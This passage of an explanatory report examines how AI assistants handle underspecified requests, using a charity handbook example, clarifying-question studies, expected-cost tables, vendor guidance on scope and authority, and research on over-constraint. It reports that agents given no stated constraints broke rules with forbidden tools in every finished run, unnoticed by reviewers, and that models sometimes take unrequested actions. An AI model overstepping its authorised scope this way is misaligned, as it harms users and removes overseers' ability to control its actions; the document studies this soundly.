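| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126 |
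| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a rough measure of its effort.)

Unclear goals mostly stopped agents from finishing, as did unclear context. Agents also used the most tokens when the context was unclear, perhaps because they had to find and compare possible sources. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with full information, but every run that finished had broken a rule, and a person who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong.

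That zero is weak evidence about how careful the agents were, because the tasks included tools that opened protected data or did things outside the rules, and an agent can hardly respect a prohibition it has never seen. The result does show that the intended rules gave almost no protection when they were left unstated, at least where a forbidden tool was easy to reach.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions would have helped if someone had answered them. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the average result for the same task, model and harness under full information. Answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents asked a question in 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal and in 4.9% of those with missing constraints.

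Huang and colleagues advise people to state constraints first, then the result they want, then the inputs the agent will need. In the handbook request, the coordinator would first add a sentence telling the agent to leave the expenses rates and the old versions as they are and to send nothing. The advice follows from their results, but nobody has tested whether people who take it get better work.

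Other tasks may call for a different order. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how strongly different kinds of missing information were associated with success across 700 underspecified software tasks. Details of the error had the strongest association, followed by details of the implementation and the software environment, and all of these mattered more than abstract statements of the goal. A likely reason is that a bug report already implies the goal of fixing the bug. The ranking also concerns what helps an agent succeed at the repair, whereas the reason for stating constraints first is that a successful repair could conceal violations of them.

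AM-Bench has a more basic limitation as evidence for fuller requests. Each task kept one intended result across all seven versions, so every gap counted as an accidental omission. An agent asked for "a suitable summary" of a file failed unless it produced the line count specified in the full version. Someone who had deliberately left the form of the summary to the agent might have been happy with several others. The benchmark shows the harm of leaving out a detail that matters, but not how often the details people leave out matter.

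### Teaching an assistant what to ask

A person can't write down a requirement that hasn't occurred to them, which is one reason to have the assistant ask. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to choose its questions well. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite what was left as an ordinary request. Another model, which had the full description, played the user and answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, asked one question for each hidden detail and then wrote a description for an image generator. Training rewarded the assistant according to the share of hidden details in its description.

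When a simulated user answered every question, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

The researchers then tried both models with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a copy of it, and answered questions until they chose to stop. With the trained model, participants gave 2.81 answers on average and took 440 seconds, compared with 4.90 answers and 534 seconds with the other model. Their images also came out closer to the photographs. But although they answered fewer questions, the average exchange grew from 195 words to 267, with questions about 21 words longer and answers about 17 words longer.

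The model was worse at deciding when to stop asking. Trained versions that could choose how many questions to ask simulated users usually asked too few, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they asked one question per hidden detail. In the study with people, the participants decided when to stop.

The participants also had the unusual advantage of keeping the photograph in front of them, so they could look up the right answer to any question about it. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real delegation often involves preferences that change, details that can acceptably vary, and decisions that people want the assistant to make. Their study therefore supports asking about things the person already knows, but it does not show how well the method works in these other cases.

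### Four kinds of unknown

Shihipar's July 2026 guide focuses more on people who have no photograph to consult. He sorts what a person brings to a task into four kinds, which the handbook can illustrate.

| Kind | What it covers | In the handbook request |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | What the person puts in the prompt | The handbook must be ready before Thursday's meeting |
| Known unknowns | What the person knows they haven't worked out | Whether home visits need a separate section |
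| Unknown knowns | What is too obvious to write down, but recognisable on sight | The trustees set the expenses rates |
| Unknown unknowns | What the person hasn't considered at all | Volunteers who visit alone may need their own safety rules |

Shihipar's unknown knowns include accidental omissions, but also tastes he can't put into words until he sees an example, which are closer to unformed preferences. For unknown unknowns, he asks Claude for a "blind spot pass", in which it looks for things he hasn't considered and explains them to him. For tastes he can't describe, he asks for quick prototypes, such as four very different designs for the same page.

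Once these have narrowed things down, he has the model interview him. He describes the problem and asks for one question at a time about anything ambiguous, prioritising questions whose answers would change the program's basic structure. The coordinator could do the same by adding a sentence: "Before you start, ask me about anything that would change how you organise the handbook." This kind of interview starts with the decisions that would take the most work to reverse. The assistant also doesn't have to judge whether the person would welcome questions, because the person has asked for them.

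Next, Shihipar asks for a written plan that begins with the decisions he is most likely to change. He tells Claude to leave the mechanical changes to the end, adding "I trust you on that part". Claude keeps a file of notes during the work. If it has to depart from the plan, it chooses the conservative option, records what it did as a stated assumption and carries on.

None of the four kinds covers a choice left open on purpose. Shihipar does delegate in his own prompts, though, and in the sentence about trust he hands over a whole class of decisions in a few words. He also warns that with too much detail, Claude may keep following an instruction when it would do better to change course. His advice is one experienced user's account of his employer's product, and he doesn't compare results with and without the interview.

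### When a question pays

Some questions take more time than they save. But suppose the assistant sees a 20% chance that it has misread the coordinator on some point, and a misreading would lead to 30 minutes of rework. Guessing then loses 6 minutes on average. If the coordinator can read and answer a question in 3 minutes, and the answer settles the point, the assistant should ask.

Now suppose the assistant proceeds and states its assumption at the top of the draft, where the coordinator can correct it in 5 minutes. The expected loss falls to 1 minute, so proceeding is better than asking. If the coordinator doesn't mind which reading the assistant chooses, no reading is wrong and asking wastes 3 minutes.

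| What the assistant does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Guesses without saying so | 20% × 30 minutes = 6 minutes |
| Asks first | 3 minutes |
| States an assumption that takes 5 minutes to correct | 20% × 5 minutes = 1 minute |
| Guesses when the person is indifferent | 0 minutes |

In general, a question that settles the point saves time if asking it takes less time than the chance of a wrong reading multiplied by the time needed to fix it. For a 3-minute question, the chance has to exceed 10% if a mistake means 30 minutes of rework, and 60% if it means a 5-minute correction. The assistant may not know whether the coordinator has a preference. If there is a 50% chance that the coordinator has none, the 6 minutes in the first row fall to 3, which is as long as the question takes, so asking saves no time on average.

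In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) build this comparison into an assistant. It estimates how likely each reading of a request is, simulates the possible answers to a question, and calculates how much an answer would improve its choice on average. It then subtracts the burden of asking and asks the user the best question only if some benefit remains. They name three factors, the ambiguity of the request, the risk in the task and the cognitive load on the user, which correspond to the 20%, the 30 minutes and the 3 minutes above. Across tests that included medical diagnosis and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

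*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also allows for corrections after the assistant has acted. On simulated household tasks, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, about 6 points more than an assistant that always asked. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, simulated users could correct a wrong answer. The method then asked less, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

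Asking selectively doesn't always give the best final result. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with information removed, GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and made the largest overall gains, including 22 percentage points on one set of software tasks, but it gained the least per question on two of the test's three sets of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of trials on a set of simulated office work and gained more per question there than any other model did on any set. Whether GPT-5.2's extra questions were worthwhile depends on how valuable the user's time is, which these scores don't measure.

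A mistake also does more damage the longer the work continues. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at different points in long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, clarification of any kind made agents perform worse than if they had never asked. An assistant should therefore find out early whether the handbook is for new volunteers or for the trustees, but can wait to ask which incident log to use.

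Stating an assumption loses little time only if the person notices when it is wrong. If the coordinator misses the error, the full 30 minutes of rework come later. With the same figures, stating an assumption takes less time on average than the 3-minute question only if the coordinator would catch more than 60% of the wrong ones, and that rate may be optimistic. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each saw a recommendation that broke a requirement stated in their instructions, and six identified the problem. At that rate, the expected loss would be about 4.6 minutes, so asking would be better. But nothing in those recommendations drew attention to the doubtful point, and a clearly labelled assumption should be easier to catch.

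Clarifying questions can make people less careful. In the main experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. This half felt better understood and were more satisfied than the rest, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept a violation in a part of the decision that a question had covered. A coordinator who has just answered a question about how to lay out the expenses section may therefore be less likely to notice that the rates have changed. The 3 minutes in the table don't account for this risk.

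### Work that comes back

Someone who favours delegation would object that the calculation also underestimates the effort of answering. Three minutes may be enough to say who the handbook is for. But if the assistant asks how long the section on home visits should be, the coordinator has to read the incident log, which is work they meant to hand over. The satisfaction that Zheng and colleagues recorded doesn't settle this objection, because their questions were easy. Each offered two options, with a benefit and a drawback of each.

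The other objection is that people can't always answer before they have seen something. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The agent asked about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. For each, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation. Asking for examples doesn't prove that someone had no preference, and the researchers counted any written answer as a preference. Still, the result fits the coordinator who has no view on tone until a chatty draft starts to annoy them.

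The earlier calculation assumed that an answer always settles the point. If the coordinator can't give a useful answer, the assistant has used 3 minutes of their time and still has to guess, which loses another 6 minutes on average. Asking therefore saves time on average only if the chance of a useful answer is above 50%.

Saracay and colleagues also tested five leading models with simulated shoppers who had to learn what they wanted during the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given every preference at the outset, but when it had five turns of conversation with one of these shoppers, the two together chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. Some models relied heavily on questions, and GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine. But an assistant that made its own choice would have trouble too, because a shopper who had learned nothing often couldn't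 recognise the right item in the final list.

Some people who want to close gaps early already allow for this. When Shihipar couldn't judge the colours in a video, he first asked Claude for several variations to choose from. He then realised he didn't know what good colour looked like, so he had Claude teach him before going further. Similarly, the coordinator could ask for one page of the handbook in two different tones. In both cases the assistant does a little work before the gap closes, while it is still easy to change direction.

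Both objections are much weaker when the assistant is asking for permission. The coordinator can say whether the old versions can be deleted, or whether forty volunteers should receive the handbook tonight, without reading a log or seeing a draft. Answering takes a few seconds, and a 5-minute correction can't undo the email once it's sent.

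## The case for freedom over the work but not over authority

A third view is that a person's silence lets the assistant decide method, style and detail, but doesn't authorize it to send, delete, spend or publish anything. If the coordinator hasn't mentioned the order of the handbook's sections, for example, the assistant chooses one, but it doesn't send the handbook to anyone unless the coordinator asks.

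OpenAI comes close to this rule in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It expects a model with an incomplete task to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. Anthropic's guidance is largely similar. The two companies agree less about where the work ends and authority begins.

### Why a wrong email is worse than a wrong order

If the assistant orders the sections badly, the coordinator will see this in the draft and can move them. If it emails the draft to forty volunteers, some will have read it before the coordinator knows it was sent. A deleted file may be lost for good, and a payment or a published page can leave the charity with commitments to people outside the conversation.

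Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the coordinator would like the handbook sent. If it is wrong, the coordinator spends 10 minutes writing a correction and each of the forty volunteers spends 2 minutes reading it, for a total of 90 minutes.

expected loss from sending = 5% × 90 minutes = 4.5 minutes

The coordinator could answer "Shall I send it?" in about 15 seconds, so skipping the question would save time only if the assistant were more than 99.7% sure of the answer. By contrast, a wrong layout takes 5 minutes to correct, so the earlier 3-minute question is worth asking only if the assistant is less than 40% sure. If sending the email were a mistake, most of the lost time would also be the volunteers', and they didn't ask for anything.

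Part of the case would hold even if the assistant could always predict the coordinator's answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires an assistant to stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. For example, the assistant may advise someone on how to settle a difficulty with a colleague, but it may never message the colleague on its own initiative.

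OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a blogger's review of the changes, quotes a new passage on this point. The model may help a user think through a choice, but OpenAI doesn't want it to act on a prediction of the user's choice as though the user had already chosen. The coordinator needs only a good prediction for the order of the sections, but wants to make the decision about the email.

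### Whether the person asked for a change at all

Before filling any gap in a request, an assistant has to work out whether the person wants action or only information. The sample instructions in OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.6* make this distinction. When a user asks the model to answer, explain, review, diagnose or plan, it should look at the material and report back without changing anything. When a user asks it to change, build or fix something, it should make the changes on local files, within the scope of the request, and run harmless checks without asking first. Under these instructions, the model would answer "What's wrong with the expenses section?" without editing the section, but would make edits if asked to "Tidy up the volunteer handbook".

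Some messages are neither questions nor instructions. A coordinator might write, "The expenses section is a mess and the trustees will hate it." Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes a sample instruction that developers can use for this case. It tells Claude to give its assessment and stop when the user is describing a problem or thinking out loud, and to apply a fix only when asked. Anthropic offers the instruction because the model occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email or making a backup copy of some code. Neither of these sends or destroys anything, so Anthropic evidently thinks an assistant can do too much even when its actions are safe.

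The wording of a request doesn't always show whether the user wants advice or action. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions when they wanted the changes made. Anthropic offers developers sample instructions for either of two opposite approaches. They can instruct Claude to infer the most useful action and carry it out when the user's intent is unclear, or to give only information and recommendations until the user clearly asks for a change. The same sentence can lead to an edited file in one product and a list of ideas in another, and users often can't see which instruction the developer chose.

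### Filling gaps in the work

Once the person has asked for a piece of work, both companies want the assistant to fill most of the gaps itself. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" in *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of the values and conduct it wants from its models. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal.

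Anthropic also wants Claude to respect standards that the person might not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. These implicit constraints limit the assistant's latitude, though they don't concern authority. The scope of the task limits it too. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, Anthropic wants it to point them out but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, an assistant that finds a wrong phone number in the volunteer rota while tidying the handbook should mention the error but leave the rota unchanged. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask rather than make too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants.

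Under the 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should assume that users have roughly the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, and should avoid trivial questions. If the intent is still unclear, it should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in the October 2026 text about comparing job offers. The assistant may rely on something the user said earlier, such as a preference for predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

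OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers the models released in November, has the most direct instruction on the subject. When a user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. To keep the work moving, OpenAI suggests that developers tell the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. Developers can also give the model a tool for asking a question while it continues with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. An assistant could then ask the coordinator whether home visits need their own section and work on the headings while it waits.

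Both adjectives in OpenAI's phrase are needed. An assistant could reasonably assume that a charity no longer needs a 2019 handbook, but if it deleted the file, it might be unable to recover it. If it instead leaves the 2019 rules out of the new draft and says so, the coordinator can have them put back in a minute.

### Where the assistant has to stop

The companies' rules on pausing overlap a good deal, but they don't list the same things.

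| Text | The assistant carries on with | The assistant stops for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec (2025) | Actions within the agreed scope | Anything outside that scope, and costly steps where the user's intent is in doubt |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 guide | Local changes within the scope of a request to change, build or fix | External writes, destructive actions, purchases, a material expansion of scope |
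| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 guide | Authorised next steps, on reversible assumptions that it states | A significant change of scope, a concrete block, a decision the user must make, irreversible or destructive actions |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 guide | Reversible actions that follow from the request, when nobody is available to answer | Destructive or irreversible actions, a real change of scope, input that only the user can provide |

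(An external write is a change to something outside the user's own workspace, such as a post on a website.)

The entries from the three guides are sample instructions that developers can adapt or ignore. The Model Spec is a statement of aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision.

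Only the GPT-5.6 guide names purchases and external writes. The newer GPT-6.2 guide and Anthropic's guide rely more on whether an action can be undone. Suppose the assistant is about to book a £30 room for Thursday's meeting, with free cancellation. Under the GPT-5.6 instructions this is a purchase, so the assistant asks. Under the GPT-6.2 instructions the booking is neither irreversible nor destructive. The assistant must still make sure it has authorisation, but those instructions don't specify whether a request about a handbook authorises booking a room. The GPT-5.6 list is therefore safer on the view that silence grants no authority.

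The Model Spec is more exact about what a user's silence cannot authorize. OpenAI gives each of its default instructions a level, which determines who can override it and how. Context alone can override a default at the lowest level, called a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects to the user level from the root level, which no user or developer can override. A user can therefore release the model from the duty to limit side effects, but only by saying so explicitly.

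However, a user can give permission without stating it. "Invite the volunteers to Thursday's meeting" doesn't mention email, but it plainly asks the assistant to send something. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work, and accepts "explicit or implicit agreement" about which actions, subgoals and costs the user permits. A user can also agree through a setting. A programmer who has turned on automatic code changes and then asks for a fix doesn't need to approve each edit. The rule therefore lets an assistant infer authority from what the person asked for or set up, but not merely from the fact that nobody objected.

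A person can also grant authority and leave its extent open. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to "book everything" through a saved travel account. The user has authorised spending but hasn't said how much. In the recommended answer, the assistant proposes a limit of $4,000, says it is assuming the user prefers non-stop flights, and waits for approval. In another example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read. Although the user explicitly asked for deletion, OpenAI wants the assistant to offer to archive the emails instead, and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

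OpenAI recognises that this caution can backfire, because users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. The GPT-5.6 guide also warns that repeating "ask first" in a model's instructions can make it seek approval for safe, expected steps. OpenAI's remedy in the 2025 Model Spec is to settle the scope once, near the start, and record it in a form that software can check. For the handbook, the record might allow the assistant to edit files in one folder until five o'clock on Thursday, without spending money, and require it to keep the old versions and send nothing. The coordinator would approve these four lines once.

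### Sorting the handbook request

Applied to the coordinator's eight words, the rule gives these results.

| Left unsaid | Concerns | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the sections | Work | Chooses an order that helps new volunteers |
| Tone | Work | Chooses one and mentions it, so the coordinator can object |
| Length | Work | Chooses, within the ordinary range |
| Expenses policy | Both | Corrects the spelling and leaves the rates alone |
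| Old versions | Authority | Leaves them in the folder |
| Sending it out | Authority | Gives the handbook to the coordinator and nobody else |

The assistant reaches an acceptable result on all six points without knowing what the coordinator had in mind, although the chatty draft will still need one correction. The example favors the rule because this coordinator is cautious. A coordinator who wanted the handbook already sent to everyone would be disappointed, but could fix that with a one-line reply. If the assistant had guessed that it should send the handbook and the coordinator was cautious, no reply could undo it.

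### Where work and authority run together

The expenses policy appears under both headings because changing the words of a rule can change the rule. Suppose the old handbook says "Volunteers can claim travel costs, and meals on full-day shifts," and the assistant rewrites this as "Volunteers on full-day shifts can claim travel costs and meals." Under the new wording, volunteers on half-day shifts can't claim travel costs. The assistant has sent and deleted nothing, and anyone could change the sentence back, but if the coordinator doesn't notice before Thursday, the charity may adopt the new rule without anyone having chosen it.

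A defender of the distinction can reply that a draft binds nobody, so the authority stays with whoever adopts it. This holds only if the coordinator notices the change, and most people in the pilot by Zheng and colleagues did not notice a broken requirement.

It would be better to classify edits by their effect, so that the assistant may reword a rule but not change whom it covers or what it allows. Anthropic's essay example draws a similar line between flow and content. But a handbook consists largely of rules, and an assistant that rewords one badly may not detect that its meaning has changed. It can reduce this risk by listing the old and new versions of every reworded rule side by side, though it must still judge what counts as a rule.

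Reversible actions can still cause trouble when other people see them. Suppose the handbook is a live document and all forty volunteers have the link. The assistant moves the emergency numbers from the first page to the last. It can move them back at any time, but until it does, a volunteer standing outside a locked house can't find the number to ring. The GPT-6.2 guide permits a milder kind of visible change. Its examples of steps the model can take on its own include creating draft pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, marked as unfinished. Colleagues with access to the code can usually see these drafts, but a team that uses them all the time will hardly notice another one.

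Defenders have a good practical answer here, because the assistant can often do the work without taking the step that needs authority. It can edit a copy of the live document, write an email without sending it, or move a file to an archive folder instead of deleting it. At the end, the coordinator only has to decide whether to replace the old handbook. This doesn't help when the task has to happen in public, such as answering comments on the charity's website, but a person who asks for that has already authorised some public action.

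Money is harder to separate from method, because every method costs something. The 2025 Model Spec lists buying tickets, handing work to another agent, and generating text among the side effects of an assistant's work, the last because it uses the user's time and money. Taken literally, a ban on unapproved spending would therefore prevent the assistant from writing anything. A defender might exempt running costs that the user has already accepted, such as a monthly subscription, and require approval only for new charges. This rule works for a paid service that transcribes scanned incident forms, which would need approval because the coordinator has never agreed to buy it.

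The rule works less well when the user pays by the amount of computing. The assistant could read the incident log itself for 40p, or set a large team of agents to analyse it for £40. Both charges would go to the same account under the same contract, and the choice looks like one of method. The charges differ only in amount, which the coordinator hasn't mentioned. The assistant can assume a modest limit and ask before exceeding it, or propose a figure, as in the London example. Either way, the rule has to allow a little spending that nobody expressly approved.

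A small detail of the work can also disclose private information. In an example from the October 2026 Model Spec, a user tells the model to find a nearby restaurant and order chicken pad Thai if it costs under $20. This gives the model permission to spend the money, but the model can see from an old order confirmation that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to place the order without mentioning the allergy, and also to add an allergy note without asking, because the note would give the restaurant medical information the user hasn't chosen to share. The approved response is to ask the user about adding a note before placing the order. The blogger who reviewed the revision thinks the example is odd, since the dish normally contains peanuts, but agrees with the general point.

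Waiting for permission can also have irreversible results. Suppose the assistant finishes on Wednesday evening and finds that the print shop's cutoff for Thursday orders is nine o'clock. The coordinator isn't answering messages. If the assistant does nothing, the meeting will have no printed handbooks, and no later decision can change that. Someone who cared only about avoiding irreversible losses would have to compare the missed deadline with an unwanted £25 bill, and might well place the order.

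Defenders of the rule generally have to accept the missed deadline. They can reply that the assistant should have looked up the closing time on Monday, when the coordinator could still answer, and that it can at least leave the order ready to submit. They can add that a coordinator who would rather risk £25 than miss the deadline can tell the assistant so in advance. But the coordinator would need to have thought about the print shop, and people who leave a lot unsaid in a request often haven't thought about such details.

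## Whether more instructions make the output worse

A coordinator who tried to specify everything, down to the print shop's closing time, would send a much longer request and might get a worse handbook. People call this over-constraint, a term they use for at least four different problems.

| Problem | In the handbook request | How it could lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requirements | Nineteen points about headings, fonts and wording, with the expenses rates as number twelve | The assistant misses some of them, perhaps including number twelve |
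| Prescribed steps | "Read every old version, list the differences, then rewrite each section in turn" | The assistant keeps to the steps when a better method is available |
| Repeated or conflicting rules | "Keep it brief" at the top and "explain everything fully" at the end | The assistant wastes effort reconciling them, or follows the wrong one |
| Requirements fixed before the facts are known | "Half a page on home visits", from someone who hasn't read the incident log | The assistant obeys, and the section is too short |

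These problems need different remedies. If clutter makes the output worse, that is a reason to edit the request. Clutter is text the coordinator can delete without changing which handbooks are acceptable, such as a sentence that only repeats another. Deleting a constraint like "half a page on home visits" makes more handbooks acceptable and leaves a decision to the assistant, so the coordinator has reason to leave more of the request open when the constraints themselves do the harm.

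### What a constraint does to the best result

A new requirement can't improve the best result open to the assistant. Let A be the set of handbooks that the request permits, B the set it still permits after the coordinator adds a requirement, and v the value of a handbook to the coordinator. Every handbook in B was already in A, so:

highest v in B ≤ highest v in A

Another constraint can steer an assistant away from bad drafts, which helps because real assistants write only one draft or a few. An assistant that always found the best permitted handbook could never gain from one. Suppose the handbook's sections could go in ten orders, worth 1 to 10 points to the coordinator. The instruction "put safety near the front" leaves only four, worth 4, 6, 8 and 9. The assistant picks some of the permitted orders at random, compares them accurately and keeps the best.

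| Orders compared | Average score without the instruction | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 8.17 |
| 3 | 8.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.80 | 9.00 |
| 5 | 9.17 | 9.00 (only four exist) |

The instruction helps an assistant that compares up to four orders and slightly hurts one that compares five. Similarly, a rule that helps a weak model could hurt a stronger one.

The example assumes that the assistant can tell which order the coordinator would like best. Often it can't unless the coordinator states a requirement. "Leave the expenses rates alone" rules out only handbooks that this coordinator would have rejected, so it prevents a serious mistake without lowering the quality.

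### When requirements crowd each other out

The inequality also leaves out the effort of following instructions, and language models follow long lists less reliably than short ones. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured both this problem and the opposite risk, that a model will miss whatever the prompt omits. For each of three jobs (advising travellers, explaining code and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, a model's suggestions and an analysis of errors. A typical prompt stated ten of these requirements, and scripts and a language model checked the answers against all 20.

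In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and lowest for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%). Models also met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told, so developers had written down many that they didn't need to.

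On average, though, accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower when the prompt left it out. Accuracy on unstated requirements was also about twice as likely to drop when the model or the rest of the prompt changed. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% of their accuracy, almost double the rate for stated ones. For example, answers from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than answers from the May version. This matters most to developers, whose prompts have to work for many users over many months. It matters less to the coordinator, who needs one good handbook and will read it before anyone else does.

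To measure the effect of longer lists, the researchers varied the number of stated requirements from one to 19. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 98.7% on single requirements. With 19 together, accuracy was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. If success on each requirement were independent of the others, the chance of meeting all 19 would be:

at 98.7% each: 0.987¹⁹ ≈ 78%

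at 85.0% each: 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 5%

Real failures probably cluster, since a hard question can cause several at once, and that would make perfect answers more common than 5%. The lower chance of meeting each requirement matters even to someone who would accept an imperfect answer. If the rule about the expenses rates behaved like the average requirement, adding 18 points of style would raise the chance of breaking it from about 1% to 15%.

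Some of the losses came from conflicts between requirements, which careful editing could remove. Others had no obvious conflict behind them, such as the 81.3% fall in GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples". Yang and colleagues conclude that having more requirements is harmful in itself.

Reorganizing the requirements helped more than dropping them, however. The researchers tried two ways of improving Llama prompts that each had 19 requirements. One method tested different subsets, usually dropping about half the list, and raised average accuracy by 3.8%. The other mostly put the requirements in a more logical order and merged related ones, raising average accuracy by 5.8%. Both methods required repeated testing, which people are unlikely to do for a single handbook.

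Yang and colleagues published the final version of the paper in July 2026, but the models in it date from 2024 and early 2025. Later work finds the same decline, usually at higher numbers of instructions. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. With 500 words, the best model included 68%, or 340, which is more than if it had included every word from a list of 300. So a longer list can lower the share of instructions that a model follows while raising the number it follows.

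The chance of a perfect answer falls much faster. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), every model became less likely to follow all its instructions as their number rose. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested from 10 to 160 rules in different formats and positions. By 80 rules, Kutomanov reports, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of format or position.

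Kutomanov's own experiment gives the cleanest evidence that the number of instructions alone makes the output worse. GPT-4o mini received a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. The rules could not conflict, and each had one right outcome. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. But the model is old, and its accuracy at swapping words in nonsense is weak evidence of how well it would write a handbook.

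*LIFT* (2026) suggests that the strongest models now cope better when requirements belong to different parts of a document. When the number of constraints per section stayed the same, adding constraints in other sections affected these models only mildly, while smaller models kept getting worse. The strongest models didn't show this robustness on tasks without separate sections. A coordinator with many requirements might therefore do better to attach each one to the section it concerns than to list them all together for the whole handbook.

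Requirements can also make a model worse at the task. In a study by Mittal that Kutomanov describes, adding a rule about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. In the same study, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%, so repetition can be useful.

### What the companies removed

OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to write shorter prompts for their newest models, and their advice covers all four problems without separating them. OpenAI reports the larger benefit. In a sample of its internal coding tests with GPT-5.6, leaner system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures "directional" and tells developers to run their own tests.

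OpenAI credits the 10–15% to removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. These changes mostly remove clutter. OpenAI also tells developers to keep examples and style rules that express a product requirement or correct a measured fault. So the result gives the coordinator good reason to say each thing once, but little reason to leave out the expenses rule.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its most advanced models, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. This shows that those models could do without the text, not that the text had been making their work worse. Anthropic also kept some of the text, moving the instructions for reviewing and checking code into separate files that Claude opens when it needs them.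 And a coding evaluation can miss changes that users care about. In the interview with Willison, Cat Wu said that the team mainly tests whether Claude can finish a completely defined task, and is still building tests for the behaviours that annoy people.

Anthropic found conflicting rules when it read records of its own staff using Claude Code. A single request could come with one instruction to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another not to add comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. Deleting one of two conflicting rules does remove a constraint, but nobody could have followed both.

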